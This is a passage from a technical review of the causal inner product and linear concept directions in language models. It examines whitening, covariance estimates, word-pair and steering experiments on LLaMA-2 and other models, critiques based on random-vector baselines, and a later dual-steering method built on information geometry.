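"Queen" minus "king" is now (2, 0), and "roi" minus "king" is (0, 2). The steering vectors (4, −4) and (0, 4) belong to the context space, so we transform them by A^(−T), which turns (x, y) into (x/2, (x + y)/2). They become (2, 0) and (0, 2), the same as the word differences. The same vector now both measures and changes gender, and it's perpendicular to the vector that measures and changes language.

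We can recover the formula by going back to the original coordinates. Multiplying the gender direction (1, 0) by A gives (2, 0). We then treat (2, 0) as a step in the context space and undo the change of coordinates there by multiplying by Aᵀ, which gives (4, −4). Together, the two multiplications are the same as multiplying by AᵀA, which is M.

Many matrices A would work, because rotating whitened vectors leaves them whitened and preserves their inner products (*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, 2023). Park and colleagues use the symmetric square root of M. Their next paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024), whitens first and then treats context and word vectors as belonging to one space. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) builds on the same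 space. The space is convenient because ordinary cosines in it equal cosines under the causal inner product, but contexts and words reach it by different transformations, so applying A to a context vector would be a mistake.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that whitening makes concepts orthogonal whether or not they mean anything. If a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal. In the critique's example, a vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions can be sorted into invented classes such as "bleggs" and "rubes", and relationships that Park and colleagues derived for real categories hold for these classes too. LLaMA-2 7B has about eight tokens per dimension, so the exact result doesn't apply, but the critique argues that in high dimensions most directions will still be nearly orthogonal.

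This argument doesn't affect the theorems, because they assume the concepts are separable and derive a conversion from that. It weakens the reverse inference, that a near-zero inner product shows the model has separated two concepts. Park accepted that the original experiments in the second paper lacked sufficient baselines and added new ones, including randomly shuffled unembedding vectors.

### Are there enough separable concepts?

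The explicit form requires more than the unification theorem does, namely d mutually separable concepts. For LLaMA-2 7B, that means 4,096 concepts and about 8.4 million separable pairs. Even some of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues collected are not separable from each other, such as the third-person and "-ing" forms of verbs. Read strictly, the definition also excludes pairs that seem harmless, such as gender and past tense. That pair would need a past-tense word for each sex, and English has no past tense of "queen" in the relevant sense.

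With fewer concepts, Mγ̄_W would still be a usable steering vector for any causal M. It would raise W without changing the separable concepts that do exist, because the intervention theorem relies only on conditions that Mγ̄_W still meets. But other vectors would meet the same conditions, so different causal inner products could give different steering vectors, and none of them would necessarily equal the difference between two real context vectors.

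The shortage is more serious for the estimate M = Cov(γ)⁻¹, because its derivation uses all d concepts at once. Suppose there are three dimensions and three concepts: gender, language and word rarity. The readings for gender and language are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, but each has a correlation of 0.3 with rarity. The inverse covariance then gives gender and language a cosine of about 0.10 instead of 0, even though that pair satisfies the assumption. So it isn't enough to check the assumption for a few pairs of interest and ignore the other dimensions.

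Park and colleagues did run a check on all 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2. The readings for male⇒female and English⇒French were uncorrelated, and those for two overlapping verb concepts were correlated. But when λ̄_W is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, the covariance of two readings is

λ̄_WᵀCov(γ)λ̄_Z = γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z,

which is the estimated causal inner product of the two concepts. The check could have failed, so it does carry information. It is the same information, though, that one gets by computing the inner product directly, and it doesn't independently confirm the assumption behind the estimate.

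### Drawing words from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues specify that words come from the vocabulary and not from text, because text can contain correlations between separable concepts. In the toy model, suppose that "king", "queen" and "roi" each make up 30% of a text and "reine" only 10%. If we weight the covariance by these frequencies, its inverse turns the gender direction into a multiple of (4, −3) instead of (4, −4). Adding (4, −3) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 4, but it also raises those of "roi" over "king" by 1, making the output more French only because "reine" was rare in the text.

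Uniform sampling also has a drawback, because it counts rare words as much as common ones. Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues (2024) point out in *Zipfian Whitening* that "the" is about a million times as frequent as "isotropy" in English. When they drew 50 words uniformly from a vocabulary, they got mostly rare words like "skookum" and "hexahedron". Fifty words drawn from text included "the" several times, along with "of", "for" and "were". Word vectors also tend to cluster by frequency, so the choice of weights changes both the average and the covariance.

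Weighting by word frequency can greatly change the effect of whitening. Yokoi and colleagues whitened GloVe vectors and tested them on STS-B, a benchmark that compares computed sentence similarities with human ratings. The score was 46.2 without whitening, 52.2 with uniform whitening and 66.9 with whitening weighted by word frequency. For word2vec vectors, uniform whitening lowered the score from 57.0 to 56.0, while weighted whitening raised it to 66.5.

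These results don't show that Park and colleagues should weight by frequency, because judging sentence similarity is a different task from changing one concept in a language model, and the vectors came from much simpler models. Frequency weighting would also bring back the correlations that uniform sampling is meant to avoid. But uniform weights are hard to defend as neutral, because a tokenizer builds its vocabulary from text, so common words get a token and rarer counterparts often don't. If "reine" had no token of its own, the uniform covariance over the other three words would turn the gender direction into a multiple of (2, −1), and the resulting step would make the output more female and half as much more French. In later work, Park and colleagues instead weight the covariance by the model's own next-word probabilities, which makes it depend on the context.

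### Junk tokens

A vocabulary also contains word fragments, punctuation and bits of computer code. Most of these have no gender, and some belong to no human language, but each has an unembedding vector and so has a reading for both concepts. Suppose we add a code token to the toy vocabulary at (1, −2). The vector (1, −1) gives it a gender reading of 3, higher than that of any female word, and (0, 1) gives it a language reading of −2. The inverse covariance over the five tokens now turns the gender direction into a multiple of (6, −1). Adding (6, −1) raises "queen" over "king" by 6 and "roi" over "king" by 5, so the inverse covariance barely corrects for language.

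One token among 32,000 would have far less influence, but thousands of fragments displaced in the same direction could matter. Park and colleagues leave split words such as "princess" out of the word pairs, but this doesn't help because the covariance still covers every token.

Taking the inverse can make such errors worse. The condition number of a matrix is the ratio of the most it stretches any direction to the least. If the variance along one axis is 100,000 times the variance along another, the inverse multiplies an error along the low-variance axis by 100,000 times as much as an equal error along the high-variance axis. Acharya and colleagues reported condition numbers from 2,600 for Qwen3-0.6B to 284,000 for Mistral-7B. They didn't subtract the average vector first, and leaving it in can increase the largest variance, so the condition numbers of Cov(γ) may be lower.

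Acharya and colleagues also made two adjustments that address these problems. They computed a separate matrix for each language's tokens, identifying the language by its script, and they added a small multiple of the identity matrix before taking the inverse. Adding the identity term limits how much the inverse can magnify a low-variance direction. It also moves the inner product toward the ordinary one, so concepts that would be orthogonal with the exact inverse may no longer be orthogonal.

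### The free choice of D

The symmetric matrix that defines an inner product for LLaMA-2 7B has about 8.39 million independent entries. Making 4,096 concepts mutually orthogonal fixes all but 4,096 of them. The rest correspond to the diagonal entries of D, each of which is the inverse of the variance of one concept's readings over the vocabulary. Choosing D = I means measuring each concept in units of its own standard deviation. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing a unique D.

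Setting D = I is practical because the matrix M then depends only on Cov(γ). Giving different concepts different entries in D would require knowing their directions, and the estimate was meant to avoid having to find thousands of directions.

In the toy model, every causal matrix has rows (a, −a) and (−a, c), with c > a > 0. Each one turns the gender direction into (a, −a) and the language direction into (0, c − a). For steering, the choice of matrix therefore affects only the lengths of these vectors, which whoever steers the model has to choose anyway. This also holds for any concept that has the full set of separable partners.

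The choice of D affects comparisons between concepts that overlap. The change from "queen" to "roi" is (0, 1), which combines a change of language with a change of gender. Its cosine with the language direction is 0.71 when a = 4 and c = 8 (the case D = I), but 0.45 when a = 16 and c = 20, which also gives a causal inner product. A reported similarity between English⇒French and French⇒Spanish, two concepts that aren't separable, likewise depends partly on D, which the theory doesn't determine.

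## Does the causal inner product beat the ordinary dot product in tests?

The causal inner product brings separable concepts closer to orthogonal than the ordinary dot product does. The improvement is modest in LLaMA-2 7B and much larger in Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. It is much less clear that the causal product also gives better steering vectors, because Park and colleagues reported steering results only for the converted direction, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, not for γ̄_W itself.

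### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Most of the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues tested come from the Big Analogy Test Set, a public collection of word pairs sorted by relation. Ten concern verb forms, such as "accept" and "accepted". Park and colleagues added others, including four language pairs and a concept called frequent⇒infrequent, which links common words to rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". For each concept, they took the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors in each pair, averaged these differences, and rescaled the average to length 1 under the causal inner product.

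They then checked whether each pair's difference points along the concept's direction by projecting it onto the average of the other pairs' differences. They left the pair itself out of the average because including it would have guaranteed some agreement. Eleven mutually perpendicular differences of equal length, for example, would each have a cosine of 0.30 with their own average. For comparison, they projected the differences between 100,000 random pairs of words onto the concept's direction.

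The real pairs had clearly larger projections than the random ones for every concept except thing⇒part. For any concept, random differences have an average projection of zero and a standard deviation of √2 (about 1.4), because the causal inner product measures each direction in units of the vocabulary's spread along it.

Random pairs are a lenient baseline, though. Suppose we pair "king" with "actress" and "actor" with "queen". The average difference is the same as for the correct pairs, because it depends only on which words are male and which are female. The mismatched differences would still tend to point from male words to female words. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) used this kind of shuffling on older word vectors and warns that differences can show some common direction even when the pairing is arbitrary. The histograms for LLaMA-2 therefore show that female words lie to one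 side of male words. They are weaker evidence that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "actress" minus "actor", which the definition of an unembedding representation requires.

### Probing and steering

To test the measurement theorem, Park and colleagues computed λ(x)·γ̄_W for 218 French and 214 Spanish passages from Wikipedia, where W is French⇒Spanish. The products were mostly negative for French and positive for Spanish, as the theorem predicts. The direction for male⇒female didn't separate the two languages. This is good evidence that a direction taken from word pairs can be used to detect a property of running text. But the test can't show which inner product is better, because the softmax formula already pairs λ(x) with γ̄_W without using the covariance matrix.

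ChatGPT wrote prompts that "king" should complete, and the steering test used 15 for which "king" was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. For each concept C, the test added αλ̄_C to the final context vector, with α rising from 0 to 0.4. The male⇒female direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and left those of "King" over "king" roughly unchanged. The lower⇒upper direction raised the log-odds of "King" over "king" and left those of "queen" over "king" roughly unchanged. The French⇒Spanish direction changed neither by much.

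The 15 prompts are less evidence than they seem. By the softmax formula, the change in the log-odds of "queen" over "king" is

αλ̄_C·(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = αγ̄_CᵀCov(γ)⁻¹(γ("queen") − γ("king")).

The prompt x doesn't appear in this expression, so the change is the same for every prompt. The right-hand side is the projection that the histograms plot, apart from the factor α and the omission of one pair from the average. One could compute the right-hand side from the output matrix without running the model.

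| Experiment | Quantity | Uses the causal product? | Needs text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair histograms | γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) | yes | no |
| Concept heatmap | γ̄_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_Z | yes | no |
| Wikipedia probe | λ(x)·γ̄_W | no | yes |
| Log-odds after steering | αγ̄_CᵀCov(γ)⁻¹(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) | yes | no |
| Most likely words after steering | scores of all 32,000 tokens | yes | yes |

The lists of most likely words add information, because a steering vector could raise "queen" over "king" and still make an unrelated word the most likely. For "Long live the", the top two words without steering are "king" and "King". At α = 0.1, "Queen" and "queen" lead. At 0.2, "king" has dropped to fifth place, and at 0.3 and 0.4 the top five are "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". All five are female, but "Long live the women" is an unlikely phrase, so the vector has changed more than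 the monarch's sex.

Results for other prompts are less clear. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" ranks first only at 0.3. For "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the top words at 0.4 are "woman", "queen", "female" and "her", and Park and colleagues count all four as reflecting the concept. But "her" already ranked fourth before any steering, when it was probably the start of "hereditary". If so, part of its rise comes from the overlap between whole words and word fragments, which Park and colleagues name as a source of noise.

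The side effects have a predictable size. Random differences have a standard deviation of 1.4, so a step of 0.4 typically changes the log-odds between two arbitrary tokens by about 0.57 in either direction, which multiplies or divides their odds by 1.8. This holds for any direction of causal length 1, even a meaningless one, so a useful steering vector has to move its intended pairs by considerably more.

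### The ordinary product on the same concepts

Park and colleagues compared the two products directly, using heatmaps of the absolute inner product between every pair of concept directions. In LLaMA-2, most separable concepts were nearly orthogonal under the causal product. They were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary product, which surprised Park and colleagues. The causal product still did better for some concepts, such as frequent⇒infrequent, which overlapped with many unrelated concepts under the ordinary product and much less under the causal one. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary product gave no recognizable pattern, while the causal product again made most separable concepts nearly orthogonal. Park and colleagues suggest that Gemma differs because it uses the same table for input and output.

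Park and colleagues also point to the overlaps that remain. Verb concepts overlap with one another, and English⇒French overlaps with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish but not with German⇒Spanish. These patterns make sense linguistically, but a model with random word vectors could produce some of them. If a, b and c are independent random vectors of equal length, the differences a − b and c − b have a cosine of about 0.5 because both contain −b. Two concepts that start from the same words would therefore overlap even without training. In the paper's examples, "accept" appears under three verb concepts and "adding" under another three. The same arithmetic applies to French words that end one pair and begin another. How much of the pattern this explains depends on how many words the lists share, and a heatmap made with no shared words would show which overlaps remain.

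The direction for capitalization, lower⇒upper, also has a noticeable inner product with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. German capitalizes all nouns and English capitalizes the names of months, whereas French and Spanish follow similar rules. A pair such as "ami" and "Freund" therefore changes both the language and the capitalization. This overlap is harder to explain away, because random vectors would reproduce it only if the capitalization and language lists happened to share words.

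### Why the ordinary product often works

If the unembedding vectors vary about equally in all directions, Cov(γ) is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Multiplying by its inverse then changes a vector's length but hardly its direction, so the two products agree. Park and colleagues suggest that initialization or some side effect of training may have given LLaMA-2 such a covariance. In *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, Nguyen and Leng examined the centered word matrices of the chat versions of LLaMA-2 7B and 13B. They found that the singular values, which measure how much a matrix stretches different directions, fell in a narrow range after excluding the most extreme 1% at either end.

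This doesn't explain why training would favor such coordinates, when the loss is the same after any invertible change of coordinates. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues propose an answer in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. In their simplified model, each word is a list of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of them and leaves others open. For example, the context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

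They first show how correct probabilities can produce parallel differences. Suppose, in every context that leaves gender open, the log-odds of the female word over the male word equal the same constant for all word pairs. The differences "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" then have the same inner product with each of those context vectors, so they agree in the directions those vectors span. Independent concepts satisfy this condition, but real text rarely would, as the playing-card prompt illustrates.

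The second argument concerns contexts that do determine gender, after which words of the wrong gender should have zero probability. The softmax can't produce an exact zero, so training keeps increasing the relevant inner products. In a simple example with one context difference u, one word difference v and the loss exp(−u·v), a step of gradient descent adds a small multiple of v to u and the same multiple of u to v. Starting from u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) with a step size of 0.1, one step gives (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.20, then to 0.35 after a second step. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine approaches 1, and that under suitable starting conditions the word differences for a concept also become parallel to one another.

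Many pairs of vectors that don't align would give an equally low loss exp(−u·v). The alignment comes from gradient descent, which depends on the coordinates even though the loss doesn't. Training singles out the ordinary dot product among the inner products that fit the final probabilities equally well.

If gender and language are independent, learning the language of a text shouldn't change the odds of "queen" against "king", so the context difference for language must be perpendicular to the word difference for gender. If each concept's context and word directions also coincide, the word differences for gender and language are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, which is therefore causal. Jiang and colleagues warn that both conditions may fail in real language models.

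### Simulations and real context vectors

Jiang and colleagues tested the account on small artificial datasets with randomly generated dependencies between concepts. They hid some of the concepts in each example and trained a model to predict the full list. The table gives the average cosine between differences that represent the same concept.

| Setting | Between word differences | Between context differences | Word against context |
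|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts, every combination | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 10 concepts, some contexts missing | 0.957 | 0.915 | 0.934 |
| 10 concepts, some words and contexts missing | 0.951 | 0.777 | 0.855 |
| 12 concepts, some words and contexts missing | 0.896 | 0.551 | 0.696 |

The last two rows are closest to real language, where many combinations of concepts have no word. In these rows, the word differences stay nearly parallel, but the context differences spread out and match the word differences less closely. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the larger models needed more training, or that the additional zero probabilities pulled the vectors apart. They also found that, given enough dimensions, concepts became nearly orthogonal even when they depended on each other in the data. Near-orthogonality is therefore poor evidence of independence, even in a model built to illustrate the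 theory.

The match was far weaker in LLaMA-2 7B. Jiang and colleagues took 150 samples of translated sentences from a collection of books, averaged the differences between their context vectors, and compared the result with the word directions of all 27 concepts. The French–Spanish context difference aligned best with French⇒Spanish and related language concepts. They also used Winograd schemas, which are sentence pairs that differ in a word or two, such as "The table won't fit through the doorway because it is too wide" and the same sentence ending in "narrow". The average cosine between context and word differences was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones. The highest cosine between a Winograd pair and one of the 27 concepts was 0.311.

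The chance level for a cosine in 4,096 dimensions is about 0.016, so 0.042 is detectable, but the directions are still almost perpendicular. This seems to conflict with the finding that the ordinary dot product is nearly causal in LLaMA-2. If that finding holds, a concept's embedding and unembedding representations should nearly coincide, and the difference between two contexts that differ only in the concept should have a cosine close to 1 with the word difference. The most likely explanation is that "too wide" and "too narrow" change the model's next-word predictions in many ways besides size, which lowers the cosine. A more informative test, which Jiang and colleagues don't report, would first multiply the word direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ and check whether it then matches real context differences better.

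### Directions estimated from hidden states

Nguyen and Leng avoid converting word directions altogether. They run the model on contrasting prompts, subtract the hidden states, scale each difference to length 1 and add up the results. This also works for concepts without word pairs, such as truthfulness. In one version of the method they measure length in the ordinary way, and in the other they use the covariance of the unembedding vectors:

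Σᵢ δᵢ/√(δᵢᵀδᵢ) or Σᵢ δᵢ/√(δᵢᵀCov(γ)δᵢ),

where δᵢ is the difference for the i-th pair of prompts. For truthfulness and for utility (which of two scenarios is more pleasant), the two versions gave nearly the same direction, and so did a plain average. Nguyen and Leng attribute the agreement between the two versions to the narrow range of singular values in LLaMA-2.

However, the agreement is little evidence for or against the conversion formula. In the second version, the covariance only changes how much weight each difference gets in the sum, whereas multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ changes the difference's direction. If every δᵢ pointed the same way, the two versions would agree exactly in any model, however unequal its variances.

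They also repeated the steering experiment with the same 15 prompts, again editing the last layer of LLaMA-2 7B. They took hidden states for the words in Park and colleagues' lists, each followed by a space. Their gender direction raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king", their capitalization direction raised those of "King" over "king", and their French⇒Spanish direction had little effect. The competing method was principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. It moved the first two log-odds the wrong way and increased capitalization when the target was Spanish. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, which could explain the reversals, but flipping it wouldn't remove the unwanted effect on capitalization.

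The experiment shows that directions from hidden states can steer a model as intended without a causal inner product. It doesn't show which approach is better, because Nguyen and Leng didn't compare their direction with Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W. Their question-answering results also lack this comparison. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with tempting false answers, using their directions gave the right answer 62.3% of the time on average across three LLaMA-2 models, compared with 60.7% for principal components.

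### Eight languages in newer models

*When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues) extends the original tests to Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. It covers all 28 pairings of four Germanic and four Romance languages, and three other concepts. Most language pairs had a recognizable common direction. The signal was weaker for closely related languages such as Dutch and Swedish, and clearest for simple concepts such as male⇒female.

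Under the causal product, most pairs of language directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The paper acknowledges that whitening in many dimensions can produce this by itself, so it puts more weight on the exceptions, which tended to reflect similarities between languages. For example, the direction for Italian⇒Portuguese partly separated French from Spanish text, although it involves neither language. As in LLaMA-2, directions involving German overlapped with capitalization.

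The 28 pairings provide fewer than 28 independent tests. If the same translated words are used throughout, English⇒French plus French⇒German equals English⇒German, so eight languages yield only seven independent directions. Also, a word spelled the same in Spanish and Portuguese can be a single token with a single vector. The paper acknowledges that some of the overlap may come from such surface features. It also reports that the causal product reduces the overlap between language directions, but its heatmaps show only the causal product, so readers can't compare it with the ordinary dot product.

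Steering changed the log-odds in the expected direction in all three models, by amounts that varied with the language pair, but it gave only limited control over the text the models then wrote. For practical uses, such as making a model answer in Spanish, this limited control matters more than an imperfect heatmap.

### What random vectors reproduce

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha and colleagues ran several of the missing controls on Gemma-2B, using the code from Park and colleagues' second paper, on categories and hierarchies. When they replaced categories such as animals with five made-up categories of about 100 unrelated things each, the vectors showed the same orthogonal pattern. Real categories also showed it when the unembedding vectors were random and untrained. Golechha and colleagues calculated that chance alone gives cosines of about 1/√n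 in n dimensions, which is 0.022 for Gemma-2B, so an inner product would have to be clearly below this to count as unusually close to zero.

Golechha and colleagues also reported that joy and sadness came out orthogonal, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Park disputed this in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. He wrote that the plot had not used an estimated vector for joy, and that when he estimated both vectors from the same word lists, their cosine was 0.22. That is ten times the chance level, so the vectors aren't orthogonal, but they aren't opposites either, because the cosine is positive. Golechha and colleagues report a further reply from Park and his coauthors, who said that some contexts make both "sad" and "joy" more likely, so the theory doesn't require the two to be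 opposed. Golechha and colleagues remained concerned about the implications for steering, since one would like to reduce sadness by moving toward joy.

In Park's new controls, the orthogonality predicted for hierarchies disappeared when he assigned categories to random parents, so high dimension alone can't explain it. It remained when he shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, because the vectors for a category and its parent were still estimated from some of the same words. When he estimated those two vectors from separate words, the orthogonality disappeared for the shuffled unembeddings but not for the real ones. This is the best evidence that trained vectors contain structure that whitening doesn't create, although it concerns hierarchies and not the 27 concepts in LLaMA-2.

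Random vectors would not reproduce two of the LLaMA-2 results. In the word-pair projections, a direction averaged from random vectors wouldn't line up with a pair left out of the average, and in the Wikipedia probe, random word vectors would have no connection with the language of a passage. The many near-zero entries in the heatmap and the gender direction's failure to affect capitalization are weak evidence, because two unrelated random directions would give the same results. The Gemma-2B comparison is stronger evidence than these but weaker than the first two results. It shows that the ordinary dot product is a poor choice for that model's concept directions, but an inner product that made everything nearly orthogonal would also have looked better.

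Acharya and colleagues compared whitening with the true covariance matrix to whitening with a decoy, which kept the true matrix's variances but assigned them to randomly chosen axes. They used a rotation to predict concept directions in one language from the corresponding directions in another, either directly or after whitening both sides. Across 17 models and four language pairs, whitening with the true matrix beat the plain rotation 50.3% of the time, and whitening with the decoy beat it 51.0% of the time. Either kind of whitening raised the average cosine by only about 0.001.

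Two weaknesses in this test limit how much it counts against the causal inner product. Acharya and colleagues describe concept vectors that come from hidden states, but their formula whitens them by the rule for word vectors. They also added 0.1 to every variance before whitening. If most variances in the output matrix are much smaller than that, the adjusted covariance matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and all three methods would give nearly the same answer. The result shows that this way of using the covariance doesn't help to carry concepts between languages, but it doesn't settle whether Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W is a better steering vector than γ̄_W.

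### Editing only the last step

All of these king-and-queen experiments change the final layer's output. Park and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the causal inner product to the intermediate layers.

The restriction matters because adding a vector to λ(x) shifts each word's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the prompt. The gender vector makes "queen" more likely after "Long live the", and it raises the score of "queen" relative to "king" by the same amount in a sentence about chess. No later layer can adjust the change to the context, and the edit affects later text only through the words the model chooses. A vector added in a middle layer passes through further computation before it reaches the output matrix, and neither the theorems nor these experiments predict what that computation does to it.

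## Can one fixed inner product serve every context?

The causal inner product gives each concept the same steering vector after every prompt. Park and two colleagues introduced this approach, then revised it with Todd Nief in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026), where the steering direction depends on what the model is about to write. They object that the older method controlled differences between logits, and that "logit differences are not probabilities".

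Suppose a model gives "king" a probability of 50%, "leader" 49% and "queen" 1%. A steering vector raises the score of "queen" by 4 and leaves the other two scores unchanged. The log-odds of "leader" over "king" stay the same, but the probability of "leader" falls from 49% to 32%, because the larger "queen" term increases the total that the softmax divides by. "Leader" has no gender, so a change of gender alone shouldn't change its probability. Log-odds also don't measure the size of an effect well, since raising them by 1 takes a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 0.1% to only 0.27%.

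### Measuring the distance between predictions

In the new framework, two context vectors are close if they lead to similar next-word probabilities. The log-normalizer is the logarithm of the total in the softmax formula:

A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ(y)), so that P(y | λ) = exp(λ·γ(y) − A(λ)).

The gradient of A, which lists how fast A changes along each coordinate, turns out to be an average of the unembedding vectors that weights each word by its probability:

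φ(λ) = ∇A(λ) = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y).

Park and colleagues call λ the primal coordinates of a prediction and φ(λ) its dual coordinates. In the four-word toy model, λ = (0, 0) makes all the words equally likely, so φ(λ) is the plain average of their unembedding vectors, (1, 0.5).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one prediction is from another. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between a word's two probabilities, for words drawn from the first prediction. Substituting the formula for P(y | λ) gives

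KL(P_λ ‖ P_λ′) = A(λ′) − A(λ) − φ(λ)·(λ′ − λ).

The right-hand side is the Bregman divergence of the convex function A, which is the gap between A at λ′ and the straight-line forecast from its slope at λ. In the toy model, moving from (0, 0) to (1, −1) raises A from 1.39 to 2.01. The forecast rise is 0.5, so the divergence is 0.12. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 0) raises A to 2.63 against a forecast rise of 1, so the divergence is 0.24. Both steps raise the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but the second also makes the output more French and changes the prediction twice as much.

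A straight line between the same two contexts passes through different predictions in the two coordinate systems. Suppose that "He is my" gives "father" 89.99%, "friend" 10% and "mother" 0.01%, and that "She is my" gives the same numbers with "father" and "mother" swapped. Averaging the two context vectors gives each word a probability proportional to the geometric mean of its two probabilities. "Friend" gets 84%, because it is the only word that both contexts make reasonably likely. Averaging the dual coordinates instead gives "father" and "mother" 45% each and leaves "friend" at 10%.

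With a large vocabulary, the dual midpoint is the closest the model can get to such a mixture. Park and colleagues liken primal averaging to AND and dual averaging to OR. In a model that matches captions to images, the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" made a picture of a black-and-white dog much more likely than either caption did.

### Adding a probe to dual coordinates

The new paper starts from a linear probe β that gives a concept's probability in every context:

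P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b),

where β·λ is the probe's reading, b is a constant and σ converts log-odds to a probability. Euclidean steering, the usual method, replaces λ with λ + tβ, despite the type mismatch. As a probe, β belongs in the space of the unembedding vectors, and so does their average φ(λ). Dual steering therefore adds the probe there:

φ(λ_t) = φ(λ₀) + tβ.

Suppose that β is γ("mother") − γ("father"). If a probability of t moves from "father" to "mother" and the probability of "friend" stays the same, the weighted average φ changes by tβ. In the toy model, changing λ from (0, 0) to (1, −1) changes φ from (1, 0.5) to (1.23, 0.5), which is a step along the gender probe (1, 0). So the step that changes only gender in primal coordinates is a step along the gender probe in dual coordinates.

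Theorem 3.1 in the paper concerns the context vectors λ that have a chosen probe reading, β·λ = c. If one of them gives the prediction with the smallest KL divergence from the prediction at the original vector λ₀, its dual coordinates are φ(λ₀) + tβ for some t. The proof minimizes A(λ) − φ(λ₀)·λ, the only part of the divergence that varies with λ, under this constraint. At the minimum, the gradient φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) must be perpendicular to every direction that keeps the reading fixed, so it is a multiple of β.

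The other part shows that the same context vector changes everything except the target concept as little as possible. It assumes that predictions factorize by concept. For gender, this means

P("father") = P(male) P(parent) and P("mother") = P(female) P(parent),

with the same P(male) and P(female) for every other pair, while ungendered words such as "friend" have probabilities of their own. The divergence from the original prediction then splits into

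m₀ × (divergence in gender) + (divergence in everything else),

where m₀ is the total probability of the gendered pairs before steering. Fixing the probe reading fixes the probabilities of male and female, so the gender term is constant. Minimizing the total divergence therefore minimizes the off-target part.

This assumption is strict. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves that a prediction factorizes this way if and only if every pair has the same log-odds. For example, if "mother" is a third as likely as "father", "queen" must be a third as likely as "king". Parallel word differences, which the older theory required, don't guarantee this because they can differ in length. Park and colleagues accept that factorization may fail in practice, but argue that dual and Euclidean steering would still differ in how they move probability between the pairs and other words.

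Their explanation of this difference uses the KL divergence in the opposite direction. Adding a difference between average context vectors solves a similar minimization problem, but with the gender term multiplied by the total probability of the pairs after steering. That total can therefore fall as probability moves from the gendered words to unrelated ones. This happened at the primal midpoint between "He is my" and "She is my", where "friend" rose from 10% to 84%.

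### Computing the path in small steps

One can't simply pick a value of φ and look up the matching context vector. There is no general formula for it, and some values are impossible, since a weighted average of unembedding vectors can't lie outside the region they enclose. Dual steering instead follows the path in small steps, using the rate at which φ changes with λ. That rate is the matrix

Cov[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ) (γ(y) − φ(λ))(γ(y) − φ(λ))ᵀ,

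the covariance of the unembedding vectors when each word counts in proportion to its predicted probability. A small step Δλ changes φ by about Cov[γ | λ]Δλ, so moving φ by εβ requires solving Cov[γ | λ]Δλ = εβ. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the next-word probabilities at λ and the covariance Cov[γ | λ].
2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β for v, where α is a small positive number.
3. Move λ a short, fixed distance in the direction of v.
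4. Return to step 1 with the new λ, until the target concept reaches a probability of 0.9999.

For a language model with a vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens, Park and colleagues used only the 20,000 most likely tokens at each step. They solved the equation approximately with the conjugate gradient method, which uses products of the matrix with vectors without forming the whole matrix. Dual steering still takes much more computation than adding a stored vector, because the covariance changes with each step and context.

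The term αI is necessary because real predictions often concentrate on a few words. If "father" and "uncle" have all the probability, the unembedding vectors vary only along the line between them. No small change in λ can then move φ from "father" toward "mother", so the equation without αI has no solution. With αI, the algorithm divides the part of β along each principal axis of the covariance by s + α, where s is the variance along that axis. If s is much larger than α, this is nearly the exact inverse. If s is much smaller, the divisor is nearly α on every such axis, so the step contains that part of β scaled by about 1/α.

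When the model is almost certain of the next word, dual steering starts as plain addition. Those early steps spread probability to more words, which increases the variance until the algorithm can follow β in dual coordinates. Park and colleagues saw this pattern in the cosine between β and the actual change in φ. The cosine rose over the first steps and later fell as the path approached another part of the boundary.

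Exact dual steering gives the same predictions in any of the coordinate systems that training leaves open, but the regularized version doesn't, because adding a multiple of the identity matrix ties the result to ordinary Euclidean length in the coordinates used. Picozzi (2026) tested a similar regularized step in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. The direction agreed with the original to within 10⁻¹² when he transformed the added matrix along with the model's hidden states, but it changed substantially when he reset that matrix to the identity in the new coordinates. The theorem therefore doesn't justify the choice of α or of the matrix it multiplies.

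### The fixed inner product assumes a uniform prediction

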